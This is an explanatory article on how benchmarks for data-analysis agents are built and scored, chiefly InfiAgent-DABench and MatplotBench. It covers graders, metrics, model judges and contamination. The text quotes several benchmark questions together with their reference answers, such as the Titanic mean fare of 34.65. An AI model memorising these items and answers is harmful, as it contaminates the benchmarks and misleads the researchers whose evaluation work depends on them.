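# Benchmarks for data-analysis and data-science agents: what InfiAgent-DABench, MatplotBench and DSBench test

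## What a data-analysis agent is and how a benchmark tests one

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes code, runs it on data files, reads the output and continues until it gives an answer. The user supplies a table and a request in ordinary language. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs its code. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires interaction, so its definition excludes a system that writes a script in one go and never checks what happens when it runs.

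A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers can use to compare agents under the same conditions. Three benchmarks are widely used to test data-analysis agents. *InfiAgent-DABench* by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) has 257 public questions about 52 CSV files (plain-text tables). MatplotBench, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *MatPlotAgent* (2024), has 100 requests for scientific plots. *DSBench* by Jing, Huang and colleagues (2024) combines 466 questions from a financial-modelling contest with 74 prediction tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

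### One request, step by step

One of the easiest questions in InfiAgent-DABench reads "Calculate the mean fare paid by the passengers." Its data file lists Titanic passengers, with columns including name, age, cabin class and fare.

An agent would typically begin with a short plan to load the file, find the column that holds the fares and take the mean. It then writes a few lines of Python, usually with pandas, a library for handling tables. The scaffold runs the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and gives the agent whatever the code prints. If the agent has written "fare" where the column heading is "Fare", it gets an error message, corrects the name and runs the code again. Once the code produces a number, the agent checks that it fits the question and answers 34.65.

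Hu and colleagues print the full record for a slightly longer question on the same file. The agent has to add up two columns that count relatives on board, store the sum as "FamilySize", and correlate it with the fare. It writes a plan and then the code. The sandbox returns 0.20510382556972825, and the agent reports a correlation of about 0.205, which it calls weak. This pattern of alternating written reasoning with actions is called ReAct, and many agents use it.

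Zhou and colleagues write the loop in symbols. At step *i* the agent takes an action *a*ᵢ, the environment returns an observation *o*ᵢ, and the data move to a new state *D*ᵢ. The run is the sequence (*a*₁, *o*₁, *D*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *D*ₙ), and it ends in a result *R*, which may be a number, a chart or a trained model. The observation shows only part of the data. In the fare example the agent may see the first five rows and one number, so it would not see a problem further down the table. If whoever compiled the list had entered unknown fares as zero, the code would run without an error message, but the mean would be too low. Zhou and colleagues call this a silent failure and regard it as a particularly dangerous kind of error in data analysis.

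### The parts of a benchmark

A copy of the fare question on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, shows what benchmark builders add to a plain request. The entry includes the name of the data file, a constraint (use a standard method and round to two decimal places), an answer format, a difficulty label ("easy"), and the reference answer, 34.65, which the benchmark treats as correct. A grader compares the agent's output with the reference answer, and a summary metric combines all the grades into one score. The benchmark therefore has five parts: the source of the tasks, the data files, the reference answers, the grader, and the summary metric. A fault in any of them can distort the score.

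If the question had asked for the "average" fare, the median would have been a defensible answer, and the median can be far from the mean. In the copy of the passenger list used in the pandas documentation, the median fare is 14.45. A benchmark that accepted only the mean would then penalize a reasonable answer. The selection of tasks matters as much as their wording, since a set made up entirely of questions like this one would give high scores to agents that cannot join two tables. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 12.3% of them drew their tasks only from datasets that were easy to get.

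A wrong or missing data file can distort an agent's score. Copies of the Titanic list differ in which passengers they include, so an agent given a different copy from the one used for the reference answer can analyze it correctly and still report the wrong mean. If the file is missing, a careful agent will say so and score zero, while a careless one will give a number anyway, which might be right because the dataset is famous enough for the agent to have memorized the answer.

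An error in a reference answer, such as 34.56 stored in place of 34.65, makes every correct calculation fail. In a set of 257 questions, each such error lowers the highest attainable score by about 0.4 percentage points. Errors do more damage when the reference answers come from a language model, because an agent that makes the same mistake as the model gains a point. The reference answers in InfiAgent-DABench came from a language model, and human experts then reviewed them.

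The grader for the fare question uses exact match: it extracts the agent's answer and checks whether it equals the reference answer. "34.65" passes, "Roughly 35 dollars" fails, and "$34.65 per passenger" may do either, depending on how well the extraction works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found several faults, including that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rounding rule, but more than half of the apparent failures had little to do with the model's ability. Graders can also be too lenient.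 If the fare grader allowed a ten per cent margin, it would pass an agent that had dropped some of the passengers without reporting it.

When a question has several parts, an agent's score can depend on the summary metric. Another question on the passenger file asks for the mean fare in each of four age groups. An agent that gets three of the four right scores 0 under the rule of Hu and colleagues, who count a question only if every part is correct. With partial credit, the same answers would score 0.75.

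The scaffold affects every result, although it is not part of the benchmark. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the scaffold.

### Why questions, plots and predictions need different graders

A user might also ask for a chart of how the fares in the same passenger file are distributed, or for a model that predicts which passengers survived. Exact match is not a suitable way to grade either of these outputs.

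Exact-match grading suits the mean-fare question because the question is closed-form, meaning it is constrained so that only one answer in one format counts as right. This kind of grading is fast, cheap and consistent. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least some tasks. However, it requires benchmark builders to remove every choice an analyst would normally make.

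Most of those choices remain when the answer is a plot. Two good histograms of the fares may differ in colour, bin width and axis range, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would show large differences. Grading the code instead is also unreliable, because different programs can draw the same figure and a program that looks correct can produce overlapping labels. Hu and colleagues therefore left plots out of their benchmark. They considered grading the code and grading the image with a vision model, and judged neither as accurate or convenient as a closed-form question. A month later, Yang and colleagues used a vision model to compare the agent's figure with a reference figure and score it from 0 to 100. A language or vision model that grades work is called a model judge. According to Anthropic, model judges handle open-ended work well, but their grades vary from run to run, they cost more than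 grading with code, and developers have to calibrate them against human graders.

A prediction task has no single right answer, so a benchmark usually lets the agent train a model on some of the rows, withholds the outcomes for the rest, and measures how close the agent's predictions come. One question in InfiAgent-DABench gives such a task a fixed answer instead. It asks for a prediction of survival but prescribes the method (linear regression), the columns, the split into 80% training and 20% test data, and the random seed. The reference answer is an accuracy of 0.78, so an agent that picks a better method and reaches 0.83 gets no point. The question tests the ability to follow instructions, which is useful but different from the ability to build a good model. DSBench grades the predictions themselves. Its 74 competitions use 18 different measures of quality, so it also needs a way to put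 the results on one scale.

### DS-1000, the predecessor

All three teams compare their work with an earlier benchmark, *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022). It has 1,000 problems based on 451 questions from the programming forum StackOverflow and covers seven Python libraries. The model receives a description of the problem and a piece of code with a gap to fill. The grader runs the completed program on test cases and, for about a fifth of the problems, also checks that the code uses certain constructs or avoids others, such as slow loops. The DS-1000 team checked the grader by hand on solutions by OpenAI's Codex-002 and found that 1.8% of those that passed were wrong and 0.5% of those that failed were right.

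DS-1000 is thus a careful but narrow test. The average reference solution is 3.6 lines long. The code around the gap already sets up the data, so the model doesn't have to open a file and find out what it contains. The model also submits only once, with no output to read and no error to repair. In this format, the fare question would come with the table already loaded, and the model would supply the one line that takes the mean. Hu and colleagues objected that a test of this form leaves out planning and self-correction. Yang and colleagues found the plotting problems, whose solutions average three lines, too simple for current agents. Both groups were introducing replacements, but their objections follow from the format of DS-1000, not from anyone's results.

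*DSCodeBench* (2025), another benchmark for data-science code, later made a more debatable criticism of DS-1000, that its problems are loosely defined and full of irrelevant conversation from the forum. Lai and colleagues had rewritten the problems until they were specific enough to test, and they considered the untidy context a strength because real users write that way. Which view is right depends on whether the benchmark should test only programming or also the ability to work from unclear requests.

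### What a score measures and what a user wants to know

A benchmark score is an average over fixed tasks, so it does not show whether a particular answer, such as a mean fare, can be trusted. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often at random. Suppose two agents both score 80%. One is always wrong when a column has missing values and right otherwise, so its users can learn to look for missing values. The other is wrong on one run in five without any pattern, so its users have to check everything. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

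Validity, as Bean and colleagues use the term, is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, a low score caused by misplaced brackets in the answer format is poor evidence about an agent's skill in data analysis.

Reliability is how consistently an agent is right when it repeats the same task or a slightly changed one, and whether it signals when it may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also include how much harm a failure does.

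Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several causes, including scraped copies of the benchmark, blog posts that discuss the solutions, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Paraphrases also count, and they are harder to filter out than exact copies. Lai and colleagues showed that contamination can have a large effect. They tested Codex-002 on 20 problems from a collection of exercises that programmers had copied thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it was right in 72.5% of its attempts. When they changed what the problems asked for without making them harder, for instance by replacing a maximum with a minimum, accuracy fell to 23.6%. In 36% of cases, the model still gave the answer to the original problem.

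A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks. It was more common in older benchmarks, and keeping the test data private did little to prevent it. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the leading models also score alike but well below the ceiling, perhaps because the grader is noisy or the tasks are faulty. Saturation can be good news, since on a valid benchmark it means the task is solved.

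## InfiAgent-DABench: questions about CSV files with one exact answer

InfiAgent-DABench consists of a question set called DAEval and a scaffold in which any language model can attempt the questions. Hu and colleagues, mostly from Zhejiang University and ByteDance, presented it at ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference. The full set has 603 questions about 124 CSV files. They released 257 of the questions, with 52 files, and kept the other 346 private to stop them from leaking into training data. The scores they report are for the public questions.

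The public questions ask for 461 separate values, which the team calls subquestions, with an average of 1.8 and a maximum of eight per question. The files average about 9,640 rows and 11 columns. Hu and colleagues' project page still describes an earlier version of the public set, with 311 questions and 55 files.

### How language models wrote the questions and answers

The team gathered CSV files from GitHub and kept those that were mostly in English, had more than five columns and at least 20 rows, and described a meaningful situation. The paper illustrates the steps that follow with one of these files, Credit.csv, which lists people with their incomes and credit limits.

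A whole CSV file is usually too long for a prompt, so GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each file from a summary of the table and its first rows. The description gives each column's name, content, data type and any missing values. In the description of Credit.csv, for example, the column "Limit" is each person's credit limit, stored as a whole number, with no missing values.

The team chose the question topics by interviewing professional data analysts and condensing the interviews into a list of concepts with help from GPT-3.5. DAEval uses seven of them: summary statistics (90 of the public questions), correlation analysis (72), distribution analysis (64), feature engineering (deriving new columns from existing ones; 50), data preprocessing (45), outlier detection (35) and machine learning (19). Of the 257 public questions, 107 involve more than one concept. The analysts also named visualization,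 but the team left it out.

GPT-4 then wrote the questions. Its prompt contained the file description, the concepts, and instructions to act as a teacher and write questions in batches of three that grew more complex. All the questions for one file came from a single conversation, to avoid repetition. One question for Credit.csv was to find any outliers in the "Limit" column by the Z-score method, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean.

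At this stage a question could still have several defensible answers. In response to a further prompt, GPT-4 added constraints meant to leave only one, so that those answering (the prompt calls them "students") "don't need to do any assumption or determine the statistical methods or parameters". For Credit.csv, the constraints define an outlier as a value more than three standard deviations from the mean and give the z-score formula, Z = (X − μ)/σ. GPT-4 also specified an answer format, here @outliers[outliers_count], where the count has to be an integer. A program can find the value by the name in front of the bracket, and each pair of name and value is one subquestion.

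The reference answers came from Advanced Data Analysis, an OpenAI tool in which GPT-4 writes and runs code on uploaded files. The team ran each question through the tool three times and kept the answer only if all three trials agreed. For the question about credit limits, the answer was one outlier.

Hu and colleagues give three reasons for leaving so much of the work to language models: human experts checked every item afterwards, questions collected from the internet might already be in training data, and a benchmark written entirely by people would have cost too much. The second reason applies only to the questions, since the files came from a public website and may also be in training data.

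GPT-4 wrote the questions from a description of each file without seeing the full data, so it could miss problems in the data. One question that the experts later rejected asks for a random forest, a common prediction method, to predict the column "Type" from the other columns in a file. Every row has the same value in "Type", so there is nothing to predict. Advanced Data Analysis still ran the method as instructed and returned a perfect 1.0000 for accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score. The problem is easy to see in the values, but a description that gives the column's name and data type would not reveal it. Another rejected question asks about a stock-market index "on the given dates" and gives no dates.

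### What the human checks found

Three experts with mathematical and programming skills reviewed every item on six criteria. Each criterion consisted of one or more yes-or-no questions, and an item failed if any answer was "no".

| Criterion | What it required | Items that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Suitableness | The file suits data analysis | 98% |
| Reasonableness | Question, constraints and format are natural and do not conflict | 95% |
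| Value | The question is worth asking in practice | 98% |
| Restrictiveness | The constraints allow only one answer | 94% |
| Alignment | The file contains what the question needs | 98% |
| Correctness | The reference answer is right | 93% |
| All six | | 85% |

The team kept only the 85% of items that met all six criteria. If failures on the criteria had been independent, about 78% would have passed, so items that failed one criterion tended to fail others too.

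The 7% of reference answers that the experts judged wrong had all passed the three-trial filter. Suppose the tool answers a question correctly with probability *p*, independently each time. The probability of three correct answers in a row is then *p*³, which is 0.86 for *p* = 0.95 but only 0.22 for *p* = 0.6. The filter is therefore good at removing questions on which the tool wavers, but it keeps a question that the tool misreads in the same way every time, because the three wrong answers agree. Only a person or a different tool can catch that kind of error, and the experts may have missed some.

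The pass rate for value deserves less weight, because a question can meet that criterion even if no employer would pay to have it answered. In Hu and colleagues' example, the mean of a column of salaries counts as valuable, while the mean of a column of ID numbers does not.

The restrictiveness criterion is demanding because small differences in convention change exact answers. A question that asks for a standard deviation has to specify whether to divide by *n* or *n* − 1, since NumPy and pandas, two of the most common Python libraries, have different defaults. In a file with 20 rows, the minimum for DAEval, the two results differ by 2.6%.

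The team also compared GPT-4's questions with human ones. Three experts wrote 54 questions about nine files, half on a single concept and half on several. Other experts graded these and GPT-4's questions about the same files from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written which. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on reasonableness (4.70 against 4.66) and value (4.85 against 4.73), and had a somewhat larger lead on alignment (4.92 against 4.71). Its largest lead was on restrictiveness (4.74 against 4.14), which is unsurprising because its prompt insisted on that quality. The experts also judged 216 pairs of one human and one GPT-4 question, and GPT-4's question won on difficulty in 60.66% of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that DAEval is comparable to a human-made dataset. The evidence supports this for the qualities they measured, although three people are a small sample of the analysts who might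 write such questions.

### From prompt to score

The Titanic question about family size and fares shows how the scoring works. The agent receives the file name, the question and the constraints, which forbid any extra cleaning of the data. The scaffold's prompt describes the ReAct pattern and the one available tool, a Python sandbox, with instructions to print results and not to invent the sandbox's output. The agent's code returns 0.20510…, and the agent answers that the correlation is "approximately 0.205".

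The agent has not yet seen the required answer format. Hu and colleagues found that most models could not follow the format exactly, so they used GPT-3.5 to reformat the responses. GPT-3.5 receives the format requirement, in this case a number between −1 and 1 with two decimal places, and turns the agent's response into @correlation_coefficient[0.21]. The program then extracts the value with a regular expression (a search pattern for text) and counts the question as correct because the value matches the reference answer, 0.21.

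The example's 0.205 is exactly halfway between 0.20 and 0.21, and some conventions would round it down. The sandbox's figure has more decimal places and rounds to 0.21, but that helps only if GPT-3.5's input includes it. An agent that ended with "about 0.2" would have done the same analysis but could have been marked wrong, because it had not been told that the second decimal mattered.

To measure how much the reformatting step contributes, the team also ran four models without it. These models received the format requirement with the question and had to follow it themselves.

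| Model | With reformatting | Without reformatting | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.99% | 72.76% | 6.2 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 59.92% | 44.75% | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.67% | 6.23% | 32.4 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 37.50% | 18.29% | 19.2 |

Every model scores lower without the reformatting step, and the two weakest swap places. Qwen-14B-Chat scores three times as high as Mistral-7B-Instruct when both format their own answers, but slightly lower when GPT-3.5 does it for them. A data-analysis benchmark should presumably not rank models by how they format answers, so the step makes the scores more valid. It also makes them weak evidence of whether a model's output could go straight into another program.

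Hu and colleagues checked 50 reformatted responses by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had put all of them into the required format, which suggests that this step adds few errors. With a sample of only 50, however, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. They present exact match as a way to grade without any external model, but this is true only of the final comparison, since every answer passes through GPT-3.5 first. GPT-3.5 only reformats the answers, which is a much narrower job than judging whether they are right.

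*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a later benchmark that does not reformat answers. Each of its 104 queries has its own Python checking script, which accepts any number within a set tolerance of the reference answer, ignores capitalization, and allows alternative names where they exist. With a tolerance of 0.005, such a script would have accepted "approximately 0.205" as written. However, someone has to write a script for every query, and a response that mentions several numbers might pass because one of them falls within the tolerance. Scripts can also be too strict. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark on preparing data for analysis, found correct outputs that rigid scripts had marked as wrong.

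### When a question has several parts

Besides the all-or-nothing score, which requires every subquestion to be right, InfiAgent-DABench defines two scores that give partial credit. Later papers often report all three. *DatawiseAgent* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a scaffold modelled on computational notebooks, uses the same definitions. Let *N* be the number of questions, *M*ᵢ the number of subquestions in question *i*, and *I*ᵢⱼ equal to 1 if subquestion *j* of question *i* is right and 0 otherwise.

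- Accuracy by questions (ABQ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ. The product is 1 only if every part is right.
- Proportional accuracy by subquestions (PASQ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*M*ᵢ) Σⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ. Each question contributes the share of its parts that are right.
- Uniform accuracy by subquestions (UASQ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *M*ᵢ. Every part has the same weight, so long questions count for more.

A test might consist of only the family-size question, which has a single part, and the question on the mean fare in four age groups. Three agents with different results would score as follows.

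| Result | ABQ | PASQ | UASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family size right, three of four fares right | 50% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Family size wrong, all four fares right | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Family size right, no fares right | 50% | 50% | 20% |

These agents get the same all-or-nothing score. Agents are also less likely to get credit for questions with more parts. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each part right, it has only a 43% chance of getting all the parts of an eight-part question right. In practice the parts are rarely independent, since one wrongly filtered column can make all of them wrong.

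The strict rule is still defensible. Someone who needs a table of mean fares by age group can't use one with a wrong entry, especially if they don't know which entry is wrong. Partial credit also rewards guessing when part of the answer is chosen from a short list. One of the team's example formats requires a correlation, a p-value and one of three words for the type of relationship, and a random guess at the word would be right a third of the time.

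The choice of score occasionally affects a ranking. With GPT-4o as the model, You and colleagues found that their own scaffold and a rival called TaskWeaver tied at 85.99% on ABQ, while theirs was slightly ahead on PASQ and TaskWeaver was slightly ahead on UASQ. These differences are below one percentage point, too small to favor either scaffold. Mixing up the scores can mislead readers more. The leaderboard on Hu and colleagues' project page swaps two column headings, listing GPT-4 with 74.60% under proportional accuracy (PASQ) and 78.72% under accuracy by questions (ABQ). PASQ can't be lower than ABQ, because an agent that gets full marks for a question under the strict rule also gets full marks with partial credit. The table in the first version of the paper has the headings right.

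### The scores of 2024

GPT-4 scored highest of the 34 models in the published paper, answering 203 of the 257 questions correctly (78.99%). GPT-3.5 scored 60.70%, and Qwen-72B-Chat, the best general model with downloadable weights, scored 59.92%. These models are long out of date. You and your colleagues measured 80.08% for GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, in a ReAct scaffold, and GPT-4o itself has since been superseded.

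The team also trained its own model, DAAgent, on 5,131 worked examples. GPT-4 wrote both the practice questions and the solutions, in much the same way as for DAEval and in the same scaffold. The largest version scored 64.59%, while Code Llama, the model it started from, scored 31.13%. Some of that gain probably reflects practice with this style of question and prompt, so it may overstate how much better DAAgent would do on unfamiliar data.

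Scores from the two versions of the public set should not be mixed. The earlier version had 311 questions and the later one 257. Removing faulty questions could explain GPT-4's rise from 74.60% to 78.99%, but not the gains of weaker models. The smallest Code Llama went from about 36 correct answers (11.42%) to about 63 (24.61%). Removing questions cannot add correct answers, so something about the runs must have changed as well.

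Hu and colleagues also recorded which attempts produced an error message from the sandbox. GPT-4 received error messages in 59 attempts and still reached the right answer in 42 of them (71%). GPT-3.5 recovered in 47% of such attempts and Qwen-72B-Chat in 28%. The team saw recovering from errors as a promising skill to improve, since error messages are easy to obtain and usually reliable.

When no error message appeared, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer in 37 of 198 attempts (19%) and Qwen-72B-Chat in 34 of 161 (21%). The two models were thus almost equally accurate on these attempts, and much of the gap between them came from how often they hit errors and how well they repaired them. In 37 of GPT-4's 54 failures, a user would have received a plausible number and no warning, except where the reference answer or the reformatting was at fault. Exact match is well suited to finding such failures because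 it checks only the number, however convincing the explanation sounds.

### What the constraints take away

For a question to have one exact answer, someone other than the agent has to choose the method. The team's description of outlier detection mentions box plots, Z-scores and specialized algorithms. An analyst would normally have to choose among them, but in the Credit.csv question GPT-4 has already made the choice. The method can change the answer considerably. On normally distributed data, the rule of three standard deviations flags about 0.27% of the values and the usual box-plot rule about 0.70%, so a column of 10,000 values would have about 27 outliers under the first rule and 70 under the second. A correct answer shows that the agent can apply the prescribed rule, but not whether it would have chosen a sensible one.

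Analyses often go wrong at such choices. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark of 210 tasks that include open-ended business problems, describes an agent that left two required data sources out of its plan. It then analyzed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which made every later step invalid. A DAEval question comes with a single file and often names the columns to use, which leaves little room for this kind of mistake. *ELT-Bench-Verified*, by contrast, repaired faulty grading scripts but deliberately kept some unclear column definitions, on the grounds that agents should be able to handle uncertainty.

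Constraints can also prescribe poor statistics. The prompt used to generate constraints with GPT-4 includes a sample constraint about correlation. Under its rule, a relationship is "linear" if the p-value is below 0.05 and the correlation is at least 0.5 in absolute value, and "nonlinear" if the p-value is below 0.05 and the correlation is weaker. But a weak correlation isn't evidence of a curve, because a straight-line relationship with a lot of noise can produce one too. In a file with 9,640 rows, the DAEval average, any correlation above about 0.02 has a p-value below 0.05, so the rule would label nearly every correlation between 0.02 and 0.5 "nonlinear". An agent that described the relationship correctly instead of following the rule would lose the point.

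The Titanic question that prescribes linear regression to predict survival has a related weakness. Linear regression returns a number for each passenger, such as 0.63, and sometimes one below 0 or above 1. The question asks for an accuracy score, which requires a yes or no for each passenger, but neither the question nor its constraints give the cut-off for converting the numbers. Most analysts would use 0.5, and the reference answer of 0.78 probably rests on that. Logistic regression is the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes, though economists sometimes use linear regression for them. Without a cut-off, the question lacks the complete specification that the benchmark's design depends on. This problem may also help explain why only 19 of the public questions involve machine learning, an area in which the team found closed-form questions hard to generate.

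The three-trial filter narrowed the set further by keeping only questions that Advanced Data Analysis answered the same way three times, and correctly in the experts' judgement. A question the tool got right nine times out of ten had a 73% chance of three correct answers in a row, while one it got right half the time had a 12.5% chance. Questions at the edge of its ability therefore mostly dropped out. DAEval thus never contained questions that were clearly beyond the best-known commercial tool of its day, so high scores were to be expected once other systems matched that tool. GPT-4's 78.99% in the team's own scaffold is also hard to interpret as GPT-4's limit, because a tool built on GPT-4 had supplied the answers.

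### Why the team did not use a model as the judge

Before settling on exact match, Hu and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether a language model could grade open-ended answers. Human experts and GPT-4 rated answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DAAgent to 119 questions on a scale from 0 (did not solve the problem) to 3 (solved it completely). GPT-4 gave the same rating as the experts in 66.9% of cases, which the team judged too low for a benchmark. Agreement was similar for all three models, at 66.4% for GPT-4's own answers, 68.9% for GPT-3.5's and 65.5% for DAAgent's.

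The result is a good reason not to have used GPT-4 as a judge at the time, but it is weaker evidence against model judges in general. The expert and GPT-4 had to choose the same one of four levels to agree, so a 2 from the expert and a 3 from GPT-4 counted as a disagreement even though both scores meant the problem was at least mostly solved. Agreement on a simple pass or fail could have been higher. We would also need to know how often two experts agree on such answers, since a model is unlikely to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. GPT-4 was also a 2023 model working from general criteria, and judging is easier with a reference answer.

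Later benchmarks have nonetheless taken the same approach, even though stronger model judges were available. *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark of data-analysis questions that take several steps to answer, accepts only short factual answers, such as numbers and lists, to avoid the bias and running costs of model judges. *DABstep* acknowledges that this excludes analytical reports and narrative summaries, which many users need. The grader must still handle variation in how agents write the same answer, such as "42" and "forty-two".

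## MatplotBench: plots scored by a vision model against a reference figure

MatplotBench covers plotting, which Hu and colleagues left out of InfiAgent-DABench because a plot has no single correct answer. Each of the 100 tasks has a written request, data (in the request or in a separate file) and a reference figure. The agent writes Python code that draws the plot and saves it as an image, and a vision model scores the image against the reference figure. The final score is the average over all tasks. The tasks have no difficulty labels.

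### How the team made the tasks

Yang and colleagues started with 75 example plots from the public gallery of Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, and 25 from that of OriginLab, which makes the plotting program Origin. They chose one or two from every section of the Matplotlib gallery to cover bar charts, pie charts, polar plots, 3D plots and many other types. The OriginLab examples are more elaborate and include Sankey diagrams (flows drawn as bands of varying width), sunburst charts and chord diagrams.

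GPT-4 drafted the requests for the Matplotlib examples from the code in the gallery. OriginLab's gallery has only images, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, drafted the requests for its examples from those.

The team noticed that GPT-4 had memorized examples from the Matplotlib gallery, so they replaced the data in these examples but kept the plot type and other features. They left the OriginLab data unchanged because GPT-4 showed no memorization of those examples. New data prevent a model from simply reproducing the gallery figure, but a model that remembers the gallery's code can still reuse it with different numbers. The OriginLab finding applies only to the GPT-4 of early 2024. Those figures were already on a public website, so later models may have memorized them.

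Two annotators, each with at least three years of experience in programming and language processing, independently refined every request by correcting errors, removing ambiguity and adding missing information. The team then wrote code by hand to draw new reference figures for the Matplotlib examples, and used OriginLab's own images for the rest. Finally, three researchers checked that each request described every element of its reference figure.

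This last check matters because the agent never sees the reference figure and could lose points for omitting a label that appears in the figure but not in the request. *VegaChat* (Hostnik and Sokolov, 2026) reports this problem in another collection of chart requests, where the reference charts often contained more information than the user had asked for. The check cannot remove every such difference from the OriginLab tasks, whose reference images come from a different program. A plot drawn in Python may have different fonts, shading and spacing even if it follows the request completely.

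### What the judge compares

GPT-4V receives the agent's figure first and the reference figure second. It is instructed to treat the reference as worth 100 and to score the agent's figure in proportion to its resemblance to the reference. A blank image, which means the code failed to produce a plot, gets 0. However, if the request called for randomly generated data, the agent's figure can be correct even though its points differ from those in the reference.

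The judge is not given the request, so it has to guess from the two images whether the data were supposed to be random. It also cannot tell whether a difference between the figures breaks an instruction or reflects a choice the request left open.

A resemblance score rewards the right chart type, layout, labels and colours, but is less suited to finding wrong values. If an agent draws one bar in a crowded chart at 12 instead of 21, the image barely changes, but the reader gets a false number. A different colour scheme changes much more of the image and may do no harm.

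In *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts*, Yang (2026) reran MatplotBench with newer models and described several misleading plots of this kind. One was correctly drawn as a stacked bar chart, but its values did not match the data table. Another was a radial chart with categories on the wrong rings. Yang shares a name with *MatPlotAgent*'s first author, so the rerun may not be independent of the original team.

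Yang also scored the plots using both the original resemblance score and a rubric that covers whether the figure follows the request, has the right structure, encodes the data properly and is readable. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, plots by an agent modelled on MatPlotAgent averaged 64.18 for resemblance and 78.93 on the rubric. Some of this gap may come from valid plots that look different from the reference, but the rubric may also just give higher scores in general. Scoring plots that skilled people had drawn from the requests alone would help to separate these explanations. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yang reports such a score, so it is unclear how close to 100 a skilled person could get.

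*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores a chart's appearance and its data separately. A model has to find numbers in long documents, calculate with them and draw a chart. A vision model then answers yes-or-no questions about the chart, while a program compares the underlying numbers with reference values. On tasks from scientific papers, with the input limited to the relevant experimental data, Claude 4.5 Opus passed 60% of the visual checks, but its calculated values scored 0.23 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missing and incorrect numbers. The two measures are not on the same scale, and MatplotBench supplies the data directly, which removes one source of wrong values. Still, the result is a good reason to check the numbers behind a chart as well as its appearance.

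### How closely GPT-4V agreed with people

Yang and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-4V, by having it and human annotators score the same plots, which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had made. The annotators came from computer science departments and used a written guide to score each plot from 0 to 100. For example, a plot that closely resembled the reference but had small, noticeable differences earned 70 to 89 points.

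The team then drew 100 random subsets of 25 tasks for each model and calculated the average human score and the average GPT-4V score for each subset. The correlation between the two averages was *r* = 0.876 for GPT-4's plots and 0.836 for GPT-3.5's.

Correlations between averages are often higher than correlations between individual scores. This happens, for instance, if each group contains tasks of similar difficulty. Random subsets do not have this effect. Let *a* be GPT-4V's score for a plot and *h* the human score, with variances σₐ² and σₕ² and covariance σₐₕ over all *N* = 100 tasks. For the averages over a random subset of *n* = 25 different tasks:

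- Var(*ā*) = *c*σₐ²
- Var(*h̄*) = *c*σₕ²
- Cov(*ā*, *h̄*) = *c*σₐₕ, where *c* = (*N* − *n*) / [*n*(*N* − 1)]

The correlation between the averages is therefore *c*σₐₕ / √(*c*σₐ² · *c*σₕ²) = σₐₕ / (σₐσₕ). The factor *c* cancels, which leaves the correlation between scores for individual plots. So 0.876 is a fair estimate of plot-by-plot agreement, with some added noise because the team drew only 100 subsets.

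The p-values need more caution. For GPT-4's plots the team reports *p* = 7.41 × 10⁻³³, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two sets of scores were unrelated. This value depends on how many subsets the team chose to draw. At the same correlation, ten subsets would give a p-value of about 0.001 and a thousand would give one below 10⁻³⁰⁰, even with no additional plots rated. The team drew as many subsets as there are tasks, so the reported value is close to what a direct test on the 100 plots would have given. But such a test can only show that GPT-4V's scores are related to human ones, which few people would have doubted. A confidence interval is more informative. For a correlation of 0.876 over 100 plots, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.92.

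Failed plots may have raised the correlation. When there is no image, both the annotators and GPT-4V have to give 0, so they agree perfectly without judging anything. Suppose that a share *f* of the plots failed, and that for the remaining plots both sets of scores have mean μ, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The correlation over all plots is then

*r* = (ρσ² + *f*μ²) / (σ² + *f*μ²),

which gives ρ = *r* − (1 − *r*)*f*μ²/σ². Yang and colleagues do not report how many plots failed in the human study. The table shows what ρ would be for different failure rates if the overall average was 48.86, GPT-4's score without a scaffold, and the scores of the successful plots had a standard deviation of 25, which is an assumption.

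| Share of failed plots | Average score of the other plots | Correlation among the other plots |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 0.85 |
| 15% | 57 | 0.78 |
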